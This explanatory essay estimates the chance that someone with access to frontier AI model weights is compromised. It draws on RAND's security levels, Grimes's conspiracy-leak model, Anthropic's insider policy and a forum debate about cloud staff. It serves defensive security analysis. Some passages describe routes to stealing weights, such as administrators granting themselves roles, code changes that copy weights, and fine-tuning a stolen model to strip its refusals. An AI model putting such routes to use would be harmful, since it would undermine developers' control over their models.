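# Estimating the chance of a compromised insider from the number of people who can access model weights

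## Why the number of people with access matters

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without going through its developer. AI companies therefore keep the weights of their strongest models secret, but some of their staff need access to do their work, and any of them might copy the weights or help someone else do so. The more people have access, the more likely it is that at least one of them will try. An analyst can roughly estimate how much the likelihood rises, using simple arithmetic and evidence on how often trusted staff betray their employers.

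The usual framework for thinking about the theft of model weights comes from RAND (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND on securing frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, compiled 38 methods of stealing weights, and described five levels of security against them. For each method, the experts estimated how likely a single operation was to succeed, on a scale of 1 to 5. The report adds that if attackers make many attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the estimate for a single attempt. Similarly, the chance that at least one member of staff with access is compromised is higher than the chance for any one of them.

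### What a stolen copy is worth

Training a model is expensive, but running it afterwards is cheap. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. A thief with the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The thief would also need computers and knowledge of the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which an expert might be able to infer from the weights. Those figures are old, and the stakes have risen since. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the potential commercial value of model weights in the billions.

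Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. Companies monitor a model's public interface and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief can run the model on machines that the developer cannot see and remove the refusals with further training, as Nevo explained in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares a stolen model to one whose developer has released the weights openly, except that the usual mitigations may be missing and the new holder has no reputation or business to protect.

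A developer cannot take back a leaked copy of a model's weights. By RAND's count, the weights of a model then among the best in the world had already leaked once or twice by 2024. The count is based on press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Model weights can remain worth stealing even after a better model is released, which usually happens within months. Nevo said this depends on the thief. A country competing for economic advantage wants the latest model, although a theft could still save it years. For someone who wants to cause serious harm, a stolen model is just as useful after its developer releases a stronger one. The count should therefore include people who can still access a retired model.

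### Why an insider starts closer

An outsider who wants the weights has to get into the company's network, move through it to where the weights are stored, defeat the encryption or hardware that protects them, and avoid being noticed. An insider, meaning someone whose job or contract gives them authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, can skip much of this. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers theft as well as tampering, says that outside attackers must get past a security perimeter, while insiders start with valid credentials and familiarity with the systems.

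Banerjee and Aarne (2026) add in *AI Integrity* that insiders know where the monitoring has gaps. They discuss secret modification of models, which they judge insiders "moderately likely" to attempt, given that the prospect of prosecution deters some people. That rating does not apply directly to theft, but insiders would have the same advantages of access and knowledge when stealing weights.

Insiders can also reach models that the public has never seen. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies run their most capable models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

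The estimate counts the people who can obtain a copy of the weights, who will usually be fewer than the people who know something valuable. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, so an insider who wants to steal them needs a machine that can read them and a way to move the data out. Other secrets leak by other means. In October 2026 the US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, according to SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

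The experts RAND consulted disagreed about the feasibility of many attacks, especially those that involve people and buildings more than software, but most thought insiders were a significant source of risk that deserved significant effort. RAND's security levels include protection against insiders only from the third level up. The second level consists largely of good standard practice, and the report names insiders as one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

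### How a trusted person becomes compromised

Here, a compromised insider is an insider who intends, for any reason, to take the weights or help someone else take them. An engineer who acts alone out of resentment counts, and so does one who gives in to a threat. RAND describes three main ways an outside party can acquire such an insider.

Some people cooperate for money, and others because they already have a grievance or a cause that a recruiter can encourage. Nevo's example was Ana Montes, who held a clerical job at the US Department of Justice and spoke openly against American policy in Central America. Cuban intelligence noticed and contacted her. She shared the Cubans' aim, so they didn't need to lie to her to get her help. She then passed them secrets from inside the US intelligence community until 2001.

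**Extortion** may involve physical, legal or financial threats against the employee or their family. RAND cites the accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their relatives. A recruiter who has no leverage over an employee can also create it. Nevo described a recruiter who befriends the employee and asks for small favours that break a rule but seem harmless, then for larger ones. When the employee resists, the recruiter threatens to report what they have already done. Even the first favours look bad if the recruiter turns out to work for a foreign intelligence service. Persuasion can therefore become extortion without the employee ever facing a clear decision to betray the company.

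**Placement of a candidate.** The outside party recruits and trains a person before the company hires them. The Soviet Union recruited Kim Philby while he was a student at Cambridge and directed him towards the most sensitive parts of the British government. RAND considers this route costly but effective. It also notes that many organisations select candidates by similar criteria, so a state that already has trained agents needs to make only limited adjustments for each new employer. Nevo could not say how common this route is. A cheaper variant has since become familiar, in which North Korean operatives use stolen identities and AI-generated images to get IT jobs at American companies. Gekker and colleagues report that some worked through "laptop farms", where an accomplice hosts the company's computers so that a remote worker appears to be local.

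RAND's list also includes two ways for an outside party to gain access through the organisation as a whole. An investor or business partner may use its leverage, or executives may knowingly grant access. These risks hardly depend on how many employees can access the weights, so a calculation based on headcount will miss them.

Employees' loyalty may not protect an organisation because, as RAND explains, a recruiter need not reveal who they are or what they want. They can pose as anyone and fit the story to what the target already believes. An employee who thinks AI should be free for everyone might hear from a group that says it wants to share it. One who thinks AI companies are too secretive might meet someone posing as a journalist, who promises only to report on what the model can do. One who fears that AI is advancing too fast might be told of a plan to remove the companies' financial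 incentive. Nevo thought that organisations unfamiliar with espionage instead imagine a stranger in a dark alley offering an employee millions to betray all their values, and assume that a decent employee would refuse.

The disguise makes an employee more likely to agree. It also protects the recruiter, since an employee who refuses and reports the approach cannot say who was behind it. A strong sense of mission is therefore an uncertain safeguard, because many people join AI companies with firm views on how the technology ought to develop, and a recruiter can appeal to those views. Neither RAND nor Nevo offered a figure for how often such approaches succeed with AI staff.

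The estimate leaves out careless insiders, because they do not intend to take anything and because the rate has to come from records of spies and trade-secret thieves, which do not count them. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who mean no harm but make mistakes or neglect basic precautions. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores passwords, started from a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, which remained unpatched more than two years after a fix had come out. Some cases are harder to classify. RAND mentions an employee who accepts money to try out a new product and believes the arrangement is legitimate. Under the definition used here, that person is a victim of deception, even if the product helps a thief reach the weights. The estimate will therefore understate the total chance that weights leak through a member of staff.

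### How companies and regulators assess the risk now

Researchers have more recently moved from listing attacks to asking companies for evidence. Delaney and colleagues wrote a guide to the risk reports that developers prepare under new rules in California, New York and the European Union. They sort the evidence about insiders into means, motive and opportunity. Motive covers vetting, breaches of security rules and the number of staff whose behaviour has raised concern. Opportunity covers who has access to what, with approximate counts of employees and contractors at each level. This includes access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable.

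These headings roughly match the inputs to a numerical estimate. The counts give the number of people, and the evidence on motive bears on how often one of them turns against the company. Delaney and colleagues do not ask companies to combine the two into a probability. They recommend that companies give the insider material to regulators in confidence, since a malicious employee could exploit a description of the defences. That is sensible, but it means outside analysts have to guess the number of people with access, which the company could look up.

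Better vetting would lower the risk but not remove it. Gekker and colleagues note that commercial background checks cover criminal records and past employment, so they can't detect a problematic foreign contact or a debt that exposes someone to blackmail. They want AI companies to have access to checks closer to those for government security clearances. Delaney and colleagues doubt that even world-class personnel security can eliminate the danger, because foreign agents are hard to catch. They quote Anthropic's February 2026 statement that defence against sophisticated insiders was still outside its ASL-3 security standard and beyond what the company had achieved.

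### From intuition to estimate

If a company cannot be sure of any one person, it matters how many it has to trust. As Nevo said, "it's a numbers game". No hostile organisation can get to everybody, so each person who loses access is one fewer who might agree to help, and a thief may need only one. RAND treated reducing the number of people with authorised access as a critical part of defence against insiders, though its experts disagreed sharply over how far to reduce it.

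The chance of a compromised insider should rise with the number of people who have access, but it is harder to put a figure on that chance, mainly because nobody has a reliable rate at which people in such jobs become compromised. Nevo noted that human intelligence (spying through people) has a much weaker academic community than cybersecurity. He also noted that when a spy is placed inside an organization, both sides usually prefer to keep quiet, so the known cases are an unknown fraction of the total.

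The chances that different colleagues are compromised are not independent. The same recruiter may approach several members of a team, and a dispute inside the company may embitter many people in the same month. A compromised person may also fail to steal the weights. Gekker and colleagues warn that a single insider could take years of research in minutes. That is true where one person's access is enough to copy the weights, but some companies may let staff use the weights only through software that prevents copying. Colleagues may also notice that something is wrong. According to Nevo, somebody usually does suspect the insider, and stopping the theft then depends largely on whether they report it.

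To estimate the risk, we multiply the number of people who could obtain a copy of the weights (n) by a yearly rate of compromise per person (r), chosen from past cases of espionage and trade-secret theft, and by a number of years (T). This gives the expected number of compromised people, which we convert into the chance of at least one. We then correct for recruiters who choose their targets and for causes that affect many people at once. Last, we correct for the security controls that a compromised person would still have to defeat.

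## The basic calculation

To find the chance that at least one person in the access pool is compromised, it is easiest to first work out the chance that nobody is. This avoids adding up the separate chances of exactly one compromised person, exactly two, and so on.

Let p be the chance that one person becomes compromised during some period. That person then has a chance of 1 − p of getting through the period uncompromised. If one person's compromise tells us nothing about another's (the assumption of independence, which often fails in practice), the chance that two people both get through is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for n people it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one compromised person is what remains:

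1 − (1 − p)^n

Safety analysts use the same formula for other rare events. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) applied it to laboratories that work on dangerous viruses in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*. They found four undetected or unreported infections of laboratory workers in 2,044 laboratory-years of American records, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. For ten laboratories over ten years, the chance of no escape is 0.998^100, or about 0.82, so the chance of at least one is about 18%.

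### The yearly form

Exposure in that example depends on the number of laboratories multiplied by the number of years, and staff exposure likewise depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. If r is each person's yearly chance of being compromised, the chance that one person is not compromised in T years is (1 − r)^T, and the chance that none of n people are is (1 − r)^(nT). The exponent nT is the number of person-years, where one person-year is one person having access for one year.

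For small r, 1 − r is almost exactly exp(−r), so multiplying nT such factors together gives exp(−nrT). The chance of at least one compromised person becomes:

1 − exp(−nrT) = 1 − exp(−m)

Here m = nrT is the expected number of compromised people. With 1,000 people, a rate of 1 in 10,000 and five years, m is 0.5 and the chance is 39%. The approximation is accurate enough at the rates considered here. Even at 1 in 1,000, the exact and approximate formulas both give 99.3% for the same pool and period.

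When m is small, the chance is almost equal to m. If m is 0.05, the chance is 4.9%. It is slightly lower than m because an outcome with two or more compromised people counts only once towards the chance, while each of those people counts towards m. The probability of such an outcome is only about 0.1% when m is 0.05, but it is 96% when m is 5. One more compromised person then usually makes no difference to whether there is at least one, so the chance flattens towards 1 as m grows. The chance can never exceed m, even if one colleague's compromise makes another's more likely, so m is a safe upper limit whenever it is below 1.

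The virus example also shows the flattening. As a worst case, Klotz and Sylvester used the escape rate of 2.4% per year implied by a government risk assessment for a planned laboratory in Kansas. That is twelve times their own rate, but it raises the chance of at least one escape from ten laboratories over ten years only about fivefold, from 18% to 91%.

The table below gives the chance of at least one compromised person over five years. The four rates span a wide range because an analyst has to base r on records of espionage and trade-secret theft, which leave a lot of room for disagreement.

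| People with access (n) | r = 1 in a million | r = 1 in 100,000 | r = 1 in 10,000 | r = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 2.5% | 22% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The same values recur along the diagonals because the result depends only on the product of n, r and T. Ten people at a rate of 1 in 1,000 carry the same risk as 1,000 people at 1 in 100,000. A tenfold error in the rate therefore changes the result as much as a tenfold error in the headcount, but the headcount is much easier to check.

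How much a company gains by shrinking the pool depends on where it starts. At 1 in 10,000, going from 1,000 people to 100 cuts the chance of at least one compromised insider from 39% to 4.9%. At 1 in 1,000, going from 5,000 people to 1,000 leaves that chance above 99%, but the cut still helps because the expected number of compromised people, m, falls from 25 to 5, and each of them might succeed separately. When the chance of at least one is close to 1, m is the better figure to report.

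### The pool size at which the chance reaches one half

Setting 1 − exp(−nrT) equal to one half and solving for n gives:

n = 0.693 / (rT)

Over five years, the chance of at least one compromised insider reaches 50% with about 139 people if the annual rate per person is 1 in 1,000, about 1,390 people at 1 in 10,000, about 13,900 at 1 in 100,000 and about 139,000 at 1 in a million. A company where a few hundred people have access would pass 50% only at the highest of these rates.

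The formula can also be solved for the time until the chance of at least one compromised insider reaches 50%. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, did the same calculation for how long a civilisation lasts once many separate actors have the means to destroy it. With E actors, each with a yearly chance P of doing so, he found that the chance of destruction reaches 50% after about 0.7 / (E × P) years. For 1,000 people with access to model weights, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being compromised, this gives about seven years.

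Few companies would accept a 50% chance of a compromised insider. Sotos calculated that the chance reaches 5% in about one-thirteenth of the time it takes to reach 50%, and the same ratio applies to the number of people with access. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised each year, a company could give about 100 people access for five years and stay below 5%, compared with 1,390 people for a 50% chance.

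### People with different rates

The calculation so far assumes that everyone has the same rate, which is unrealistic because an engineer with heavy debts and a grievance poses a different risk from a colleague with neither. When rates differ, the chance that nobody is compromised is still a product with one factor per person. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so m becomes T times the sum of the individual rates.

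Suppose that 990 people have an annual rate of compromise of 1 in 100,000 and ten have a rate of 1 in 1,000. The ten together contribute slightly more expected compromises a year (0.01) than the other 990 (0.0099). Over five years, the chance of at least one compromised person is 9.5%. Removing access from the ten would lower it to 4.8%, while removing it from 500 of the others would lower it only to 7.2%, but the company usually doesn't know who the ten are.

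Sotos described an extreme case, an actor who acquires a technology specifically in order to use it. That actor's chance is 1, so the chance for the whole group is 1 as well, however reliable everybody else is. The equivalent here is a candidate whom a foreign intelligence service trained before the company hired them. (Adding rates works only while each one is small. For someone who is certain to be compromised, the analyst has to go back to the product, where a single factor of zero makes the whole product zero.)

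Variation between people and uncertainty about the rate they share affect the calculation differently. Sotos wrote that any spread around a given average makes the outcome worse. That is correct for known differences between individuals, although the effect is negligible at small rates, but it is wrong if the analyst doesn't know the common rate. For example, if 1,000 people have access for five years and the annual rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, the chance of a compromised insider is either 4.9% or 99%, which averages to 52%. Averaging the two rates before applying the formula gives 92%, which is far too high. An analyst who is unsure of r should average the chances or, better, show both.

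### Turnover and growth

A pool that stays at 1,000 people for five years accumulates 5,000 person-years whether or not its members change. The number of people who have had access at some point is larger, though. If a fraction d of the pool leaves each year and the company replaces them, that number is:

n × (1 + dT)

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found that 80% of employees at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI were still there at the end of their second year. If people left at a steady rate, about 11%, 12% and 18% would leave each year. Over five years, a pool kept at 1,000 people would then include about 1,900 different people with OpenAI's turnover and about 1,500 with Anthropic's. These estimates are rough because SignalFire counted employees in general, not only those with access to weights, and because people also gain and lose access by moving between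 teams.

The larger number matters for risks that each new person brings. If 1 in 10,000 new members were already working for someone else on the day they got access, 1,900 people would bring an expected 0.19 such agents, against 0.10 for the 1,000 who have access today. Adding the 0.19 to nrT counts those agents twice unless the yearly rate excludes them. The larger number is also the right one for a rate stated per person or per career. Former members remain a risk if they kept a copy of the weights or their credentials still work.

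A growing access pool accumulates person-years faster. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported estimates by the data company Zeki that research and engineering staff had grown by about 27% a year at DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. Access pools may grow more slowly than staff, but if a pool of 1,000 people grew by 27% a year, it would accumulate about 9,600 person-years over the next five years instead of 5,000. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per person-year, the chance of at least one compromised person would be 62% instead of 39%.

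Today's headcount overstates a growing pool's past exposure. A pool that reached 1,000 people by growing 97% a year accumulated only about 1,400 person-years over the previous five years, less than a third of the 5,000 obtained by multiplying today's headcount by five. A fast-growing pool may also have few former members. Zeki's figures for 2025 show 5.7 hires per departure at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic, while DeepMind's ratio had fallen to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026. A pool that grew from 100 to 1,000 people would have had about 1,190 members in all at 5.7 hires per departure, and 1,900 at 2 hires per departure.

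### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

The best-known attempt to put numbers into a calculation of this kind concerns secrets. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long a large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden if any one participant could expose it. With r now standing for the yearly chance that one participant leaks, whether on purpose or by accident, his formula for the chance of exposure within T years is:

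1 − exp(−T × [1 − (1 − r)^n])

The part in square brackets is the chance of at least one leak in a single year, which Grimes used as the yearly rate of exposure. For a small group, this chance is nearly nr, so his formula and the one above agree.

Grimes estimated r from three secrets that came out. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 1972, Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI in 1998. For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and used the half-chance formula in reverse to find the lowest leak rate that fitted.

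| Secret | People (n) | Years until exposure (T) | Fitted leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest rate to favor the conspirators as much as possible. He found that a group could have at most 2,531 people to keep the chance of exposure under 5% for five years, and at most 1,257 for ten. A moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. The highest rate is sixty times the lowest and would reduce the five-year limit to about 42 people.

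### The errors and the correction

Three days after publication, a commenter on the journal's website pointed out that Grimes had mishandled groups that shrink as members die (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). Grimes had put the size of the group at the end of the period into a formula that assumes a constant size. His curves for shrinking groups therefore rose and then fell, which is wrong because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, reached the same conclusion with a simple computer simulation.

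Grimes accepted the point and, in *Correction* (2016), replaced the rate multiplied by time with an integral, which adds up the rate as the group changes. With this change, the curves only rise. Grimes had originally estimated that a one-off secret held by about 650 people of average age 40 would pass a 5% chance of exposure. The corrected figure was about 1,328 people within ten years. The main results stood because they assumed groups of constant size. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the corrected form with a growing group and kept the lowest leak rate from 2016.

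The 2016 formula still has a problem with very large groups. The term in square brackets cannot exceed 1, so the formula never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, even for a million people. The result also depends on the unit of time. In 2016, working in years, Grimes calculated that a conspiracy of 714,000 drug-company employees would take 3.2 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. In 2021, working in weeks, he calculated 45 weeks for 887,000 such employees. Most of the difference comes from the change of unit. Using nr directly, as in 1 − exp(−nrT), avoids both problems and reduces the corresponding time for the moon-landing hoax from 3.7 years to 1.8.

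Critics objected more strongly to the data. Robbins thought three cases were far too few, and noted that the 30,000 people counted for PRISM were the NSA's entire workforce, when the number who could have revealed it might have been in the hundreds or even tens. Grimes had deliberately used such totals because a larger group implies a lower leak rate per person. But if only 300 people could have revealed PRISM, the fitted rate would be a hundred times higher.

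Hagen (2022) published a fuller critique, *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* He objected that Grimes had sampled only secrets that came out, and that nobody knows how many have not. He also rejected the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy, because in 2006, years before Snowden, an AT&T technician described the company's cooperation with the NSA, but his disclosure had little effect. He pointed out that the Tuskegee study lasted 40 years, whereas Grimes counted from 1947, on the grounds that the study became unethical only once penicillin was known to work. Using 40 years would lower the fitted rate to about 2.6 in a million, below the figure Grimes treated as the most favourable to conspirators.

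Dentith (2019), in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, argued that the cases did not match the model at all, because none of the three people who exposed them was a conspirator. Hagen thought this went slightly too far, since all three worked in or for the institutions concerned. He also granted that a larger conspiracy is more likely to be exposed, all else being equal.

### From secrets to theft

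Only the arithmetic of Grimes's model carries over to model weights. In both problems, many people have the opportunity to cause a breach, one of them may be enough, and exposure grows with the number of people and the length of time. His corrected integral serves the same purpose as adding up person-years in a pool that changes in size.

Grimes's leak rate does not apply directly to the theft of model weights. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst wanted the public to know about something they thought was wrong, whereas a person who steals weights may want money or be acting under threat. Grimes's rate also includes accidental leaks, while a compromised insider, as defined here, acts intentionally. Telling a secret can take one conversation, but stealing the weights means copying terabytes of data. Some of these differences would make the rate of compromised insiders higher than the leak rate and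 others would make it lower, so no simple factor converts one rate into the other.

Dates of exposure are also a poor guide to theft. A leak to the newspapers is known as soon as it is published, but a theft may never be discovered, so the time until discovery is little help in estimating when a theft happened or whether there were others.

The dispute over PRISM also shows that n and r have to describe the same group of people. A rate calculated across an agency's whole workforce is too low for the few hundred who can reach its most valuable secrets, if those few hundred committed all the offences. Klotz and Sylvester had a mild version of this problem. Their 2,044 laboratory-years included types of laboratory that had none of the infections they counted, so their rate was an underestimate. Their method is still a better model for theft than Grimes's, because they divided the failures by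 all the years of exposure, including the many in which nothing went wrong. Grimes started with three failures and calculated the rate that would explain each.

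## Counting the people who can reach the weights

The access pool (n) is everyone who could obtain a copy of the weights, or get one made, using access they have or can request. A company's list of people with permission to open the weight files is a good starting point, but it leaves out administrators who could give themselves permission, engineers who could write a copying step into the software, and technicians who look after the machines. Careful analysts who disagree about these groups can reach counts that differ more than tenfold.

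One way to decide whether to count someone is to ask whether their job would give them a route to take the weights if they wanted to. This test leaves out safeguards, such as a colleague who might refuse a request or notice a large transfer. Safeguards lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, so using them to reduce n as well would count them twice.

### Staff inside the company

The count should include everyone who can read the weight files at any time, but it may not need to include people who only work with a model. RAND pointed out that most uses of the weights don't require flexible access to read all of them, so a company can give staff a restricted interface, meaning software that lets them use the weights without being able to read or copy them in full. A researcher who works only through such an interface can be left out of the count if the interface really prevents copying, but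 the engineers who maintain it should still be counted.

The next group can request temporary access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a process in which an employee who needs the weights authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Employees belong in the count if the company would normally approve a request from someone in their role. Those who may submit a request but would normally be turned down do not. Most employees in the eligible roles have no access on a given day, and many may never ask for it, but a compromised one would ask, and their ordinary work would supply a plausible reason.

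Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. This improves security if a thief now has to make a request that somebody else sees. But if the people who lost standing access can still request it, n, the number of people who can reach the weights, has not changed.

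Administrators of storage and encryption keys may never open a weight file in their work, but some of them could copy a backup of the weights or give themselves a role with permission to read them. The argument against counting these administrators is strongest where the company gives the two jobs to different people. A thief would need both the encrypted files and the key, so neither administrator could steal the weights alone. Whoever assigns the roles could take both roles, and should be counted in any case. Anthropic lists this kind of step, in which someone expands legitimate but limited access, among the six main routes of attack it considered.

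Engineers who can change the code that guards the weights have a less direct route to them. One of them could add a line that writes a copy somewhere else, or weaken a check that would have stopped a colleague. Anthropic's safeguards include extra reviews for some changes, cryptographic signatures and designated owners for critical parts of the code. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes. It makes more sense to count the engineers who can get a change into the running system with only routine review than to count everyone who can propose one, which could include most of the technical staff and seems excessive. The narrower count depends on how closely the reviewers read, which an outsider can't see and a company may not have tested.

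### Contractors and other users

Contractors are easy to miss because staff lists often omit them. A contractor who administers the storage has the same access to the weights as an employee who does the same job. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report access levels that distinguish between people who can send requests to a model, people who can train it further, and people who can access the weights themselves.

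Most contractors only send requests to the models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post on the company's second risk report, about 50,000 people working for Anthropic's data vendors used its models between May 2025 and April 2026 without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Only the vendors had vetted them. A few contractors at such vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that they took no weights.

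Business customers can be numerous too. When Anthropic gave 40 companies early access to Mythos Preview, David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people across those companies could probably use it. None of these people belongs in n on that ground alone. A user sends text and receives text, while the weight files stay on the server. (Users can train another model to imitate the answers, but that doesn't give them the weights.)

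### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) comes close to defining the access pool. It divides insiders by their access to the systems that process model weights. "Basic" insiders have no such access and cannot request it, while "sophisticated" insiders have it permanently or can request it for a limited time. The labels depend on access rather than skill, so an engineer with standing access counts as sophisticated even with no talent for deception.

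The distinction determines whom the company's ASL-3 security standard covers. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of protections that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard covers basic insiders, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and untargeted attacks by states. It does not cover sophisticated insiders, any insider working for a state, or attackers with state-level abilities. So, roughly, it does not cover anybody in n, although some of its controls, such as the second person's approval, would hinder them.

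Anthropic widened the exclusion in the same month. Until then, the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote and explained it in a changelog that also appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One danger behind ASL-3 is that a model might help many people with basic scientific training make weapons. Anthropic thought such people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft, and that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. This argument about weapons doesn't show that theft is unlikely, and the changelog doesn't include a figure for the "relatively small number".

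The policy has changed a good deal since then, but the exclusion remains. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer lists controls for future capability levels. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, includes a much more demanding recommendation for the whole industry. It applies once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. A developer should then be able to argue that its models would not significantly help even malicious insiders with the greatest access to cause a catastrophe. The necessary controls would probably have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally. Its own plans include logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders.

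According to rud.is, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of its August 2026 risk report, as it had in February, and said that no frontier developer currently meets the standard needed to stop them. It also expected its weights to become harder to protect as it rents computing power from more providers, some with less mature security than others.

### Whether a cloud company's staff count

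A developer that rents computing power puts its weights on other companies' machines. Technicians at Google's own data centres work for the same company as its model developers, but Anthropic relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On the day in November 2025 that Anthropic announced its arrangement with Microsoft, Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong, the forum he runs, that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy.

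Habryka's argument started from the policy's promise of strong protection against corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at one of the three cloud companies ordered such a team to take Claude's weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold them. He thought a competent team with this access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections extend to all of the company's cloud environments. The 2025 report on ASL-3 requires outside hosts to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, role-based access and protections against insider threats. Clinton later added that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern. His colleague Holden Karnofsky agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He took "insider" to mean anyone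 with authorised access, whoever employs them, and cited a definition by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Habryka and the people he consulted had understood the word to mean Anthropic's employees and, at most, its contractors.

Habryka thought that Karnofsky's reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. These are his guesses, not company figures. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one compromised insider over five years is 2.5% to 4.9% with 50 to 100 people and 63% to 78% with 2,000 to 3,000.

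Karnofsky doubted the larger count because he thought that Anthropic's own people would outnumber the outsiders who met the definition, and that the partners did not have thousands of people with authorised access to weights. Habryka answered that authorisation did not matter, because a thief is willing to act without it, and that the policy refers to access to systems that process weights. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves and did not know why the policy used the broader wording. He guessed that people who could only log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, though he wasn't confident.

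The count depends on whether he was right about that. Another commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff, however senior, can read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group examined the system and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He also cited a paper in which Anthropic set out what data centres would need to resist such attacks, and inferred that the company did not think current ones met those requirements.

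A cloud technician who could extract the weights alone, using the access that comes with the job, belongs in n, whether or not "insider" is the right word for them. The count excludes technicians who would also need a specialist team and a manager willing to falsify the access logs. Where the hardware protections work as described, it probably excludes most data-centre staff. An analyst who can't confirm that the protections work should give one count without these staff and another with them.

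Executives need separate treatment, because a cloud company's decision to steal a customer's weights does not depend on headcount. Habryka put the chance that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6%. The entrepreneur Max Hodak, arguing with him on Twitter, thought the chance that Microsoft even had a team for such work was close to zero, since the theft would probably be a felony and would do the company permanent damage. An analyst who takes the possibility seriously can call its probability q and combine it with the expected number of compromised people, m, for the same period:

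1 − (1 − q) × exp(−m)

If q is 6% and m is 0.05, the result is 10.6%, compared with 4.9% from the headcount alone. This assumes the two risks are independent.

### What developers have disclosed

No leading AI developer appears to have published the number of people who can access its weights. Anthropic's "relatively small number of employees" is the closest to an official statement, and Karnofsky's forum remarks add only that most of the people with access work for Anthropic.

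Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance received them. Anthropic explained that some of the material is sensitive enough to need tighter access limits, especially as the company grows. The people who can read these reports are not necessarily the people who can access the weights, so 200 cannot be used as the value of n.

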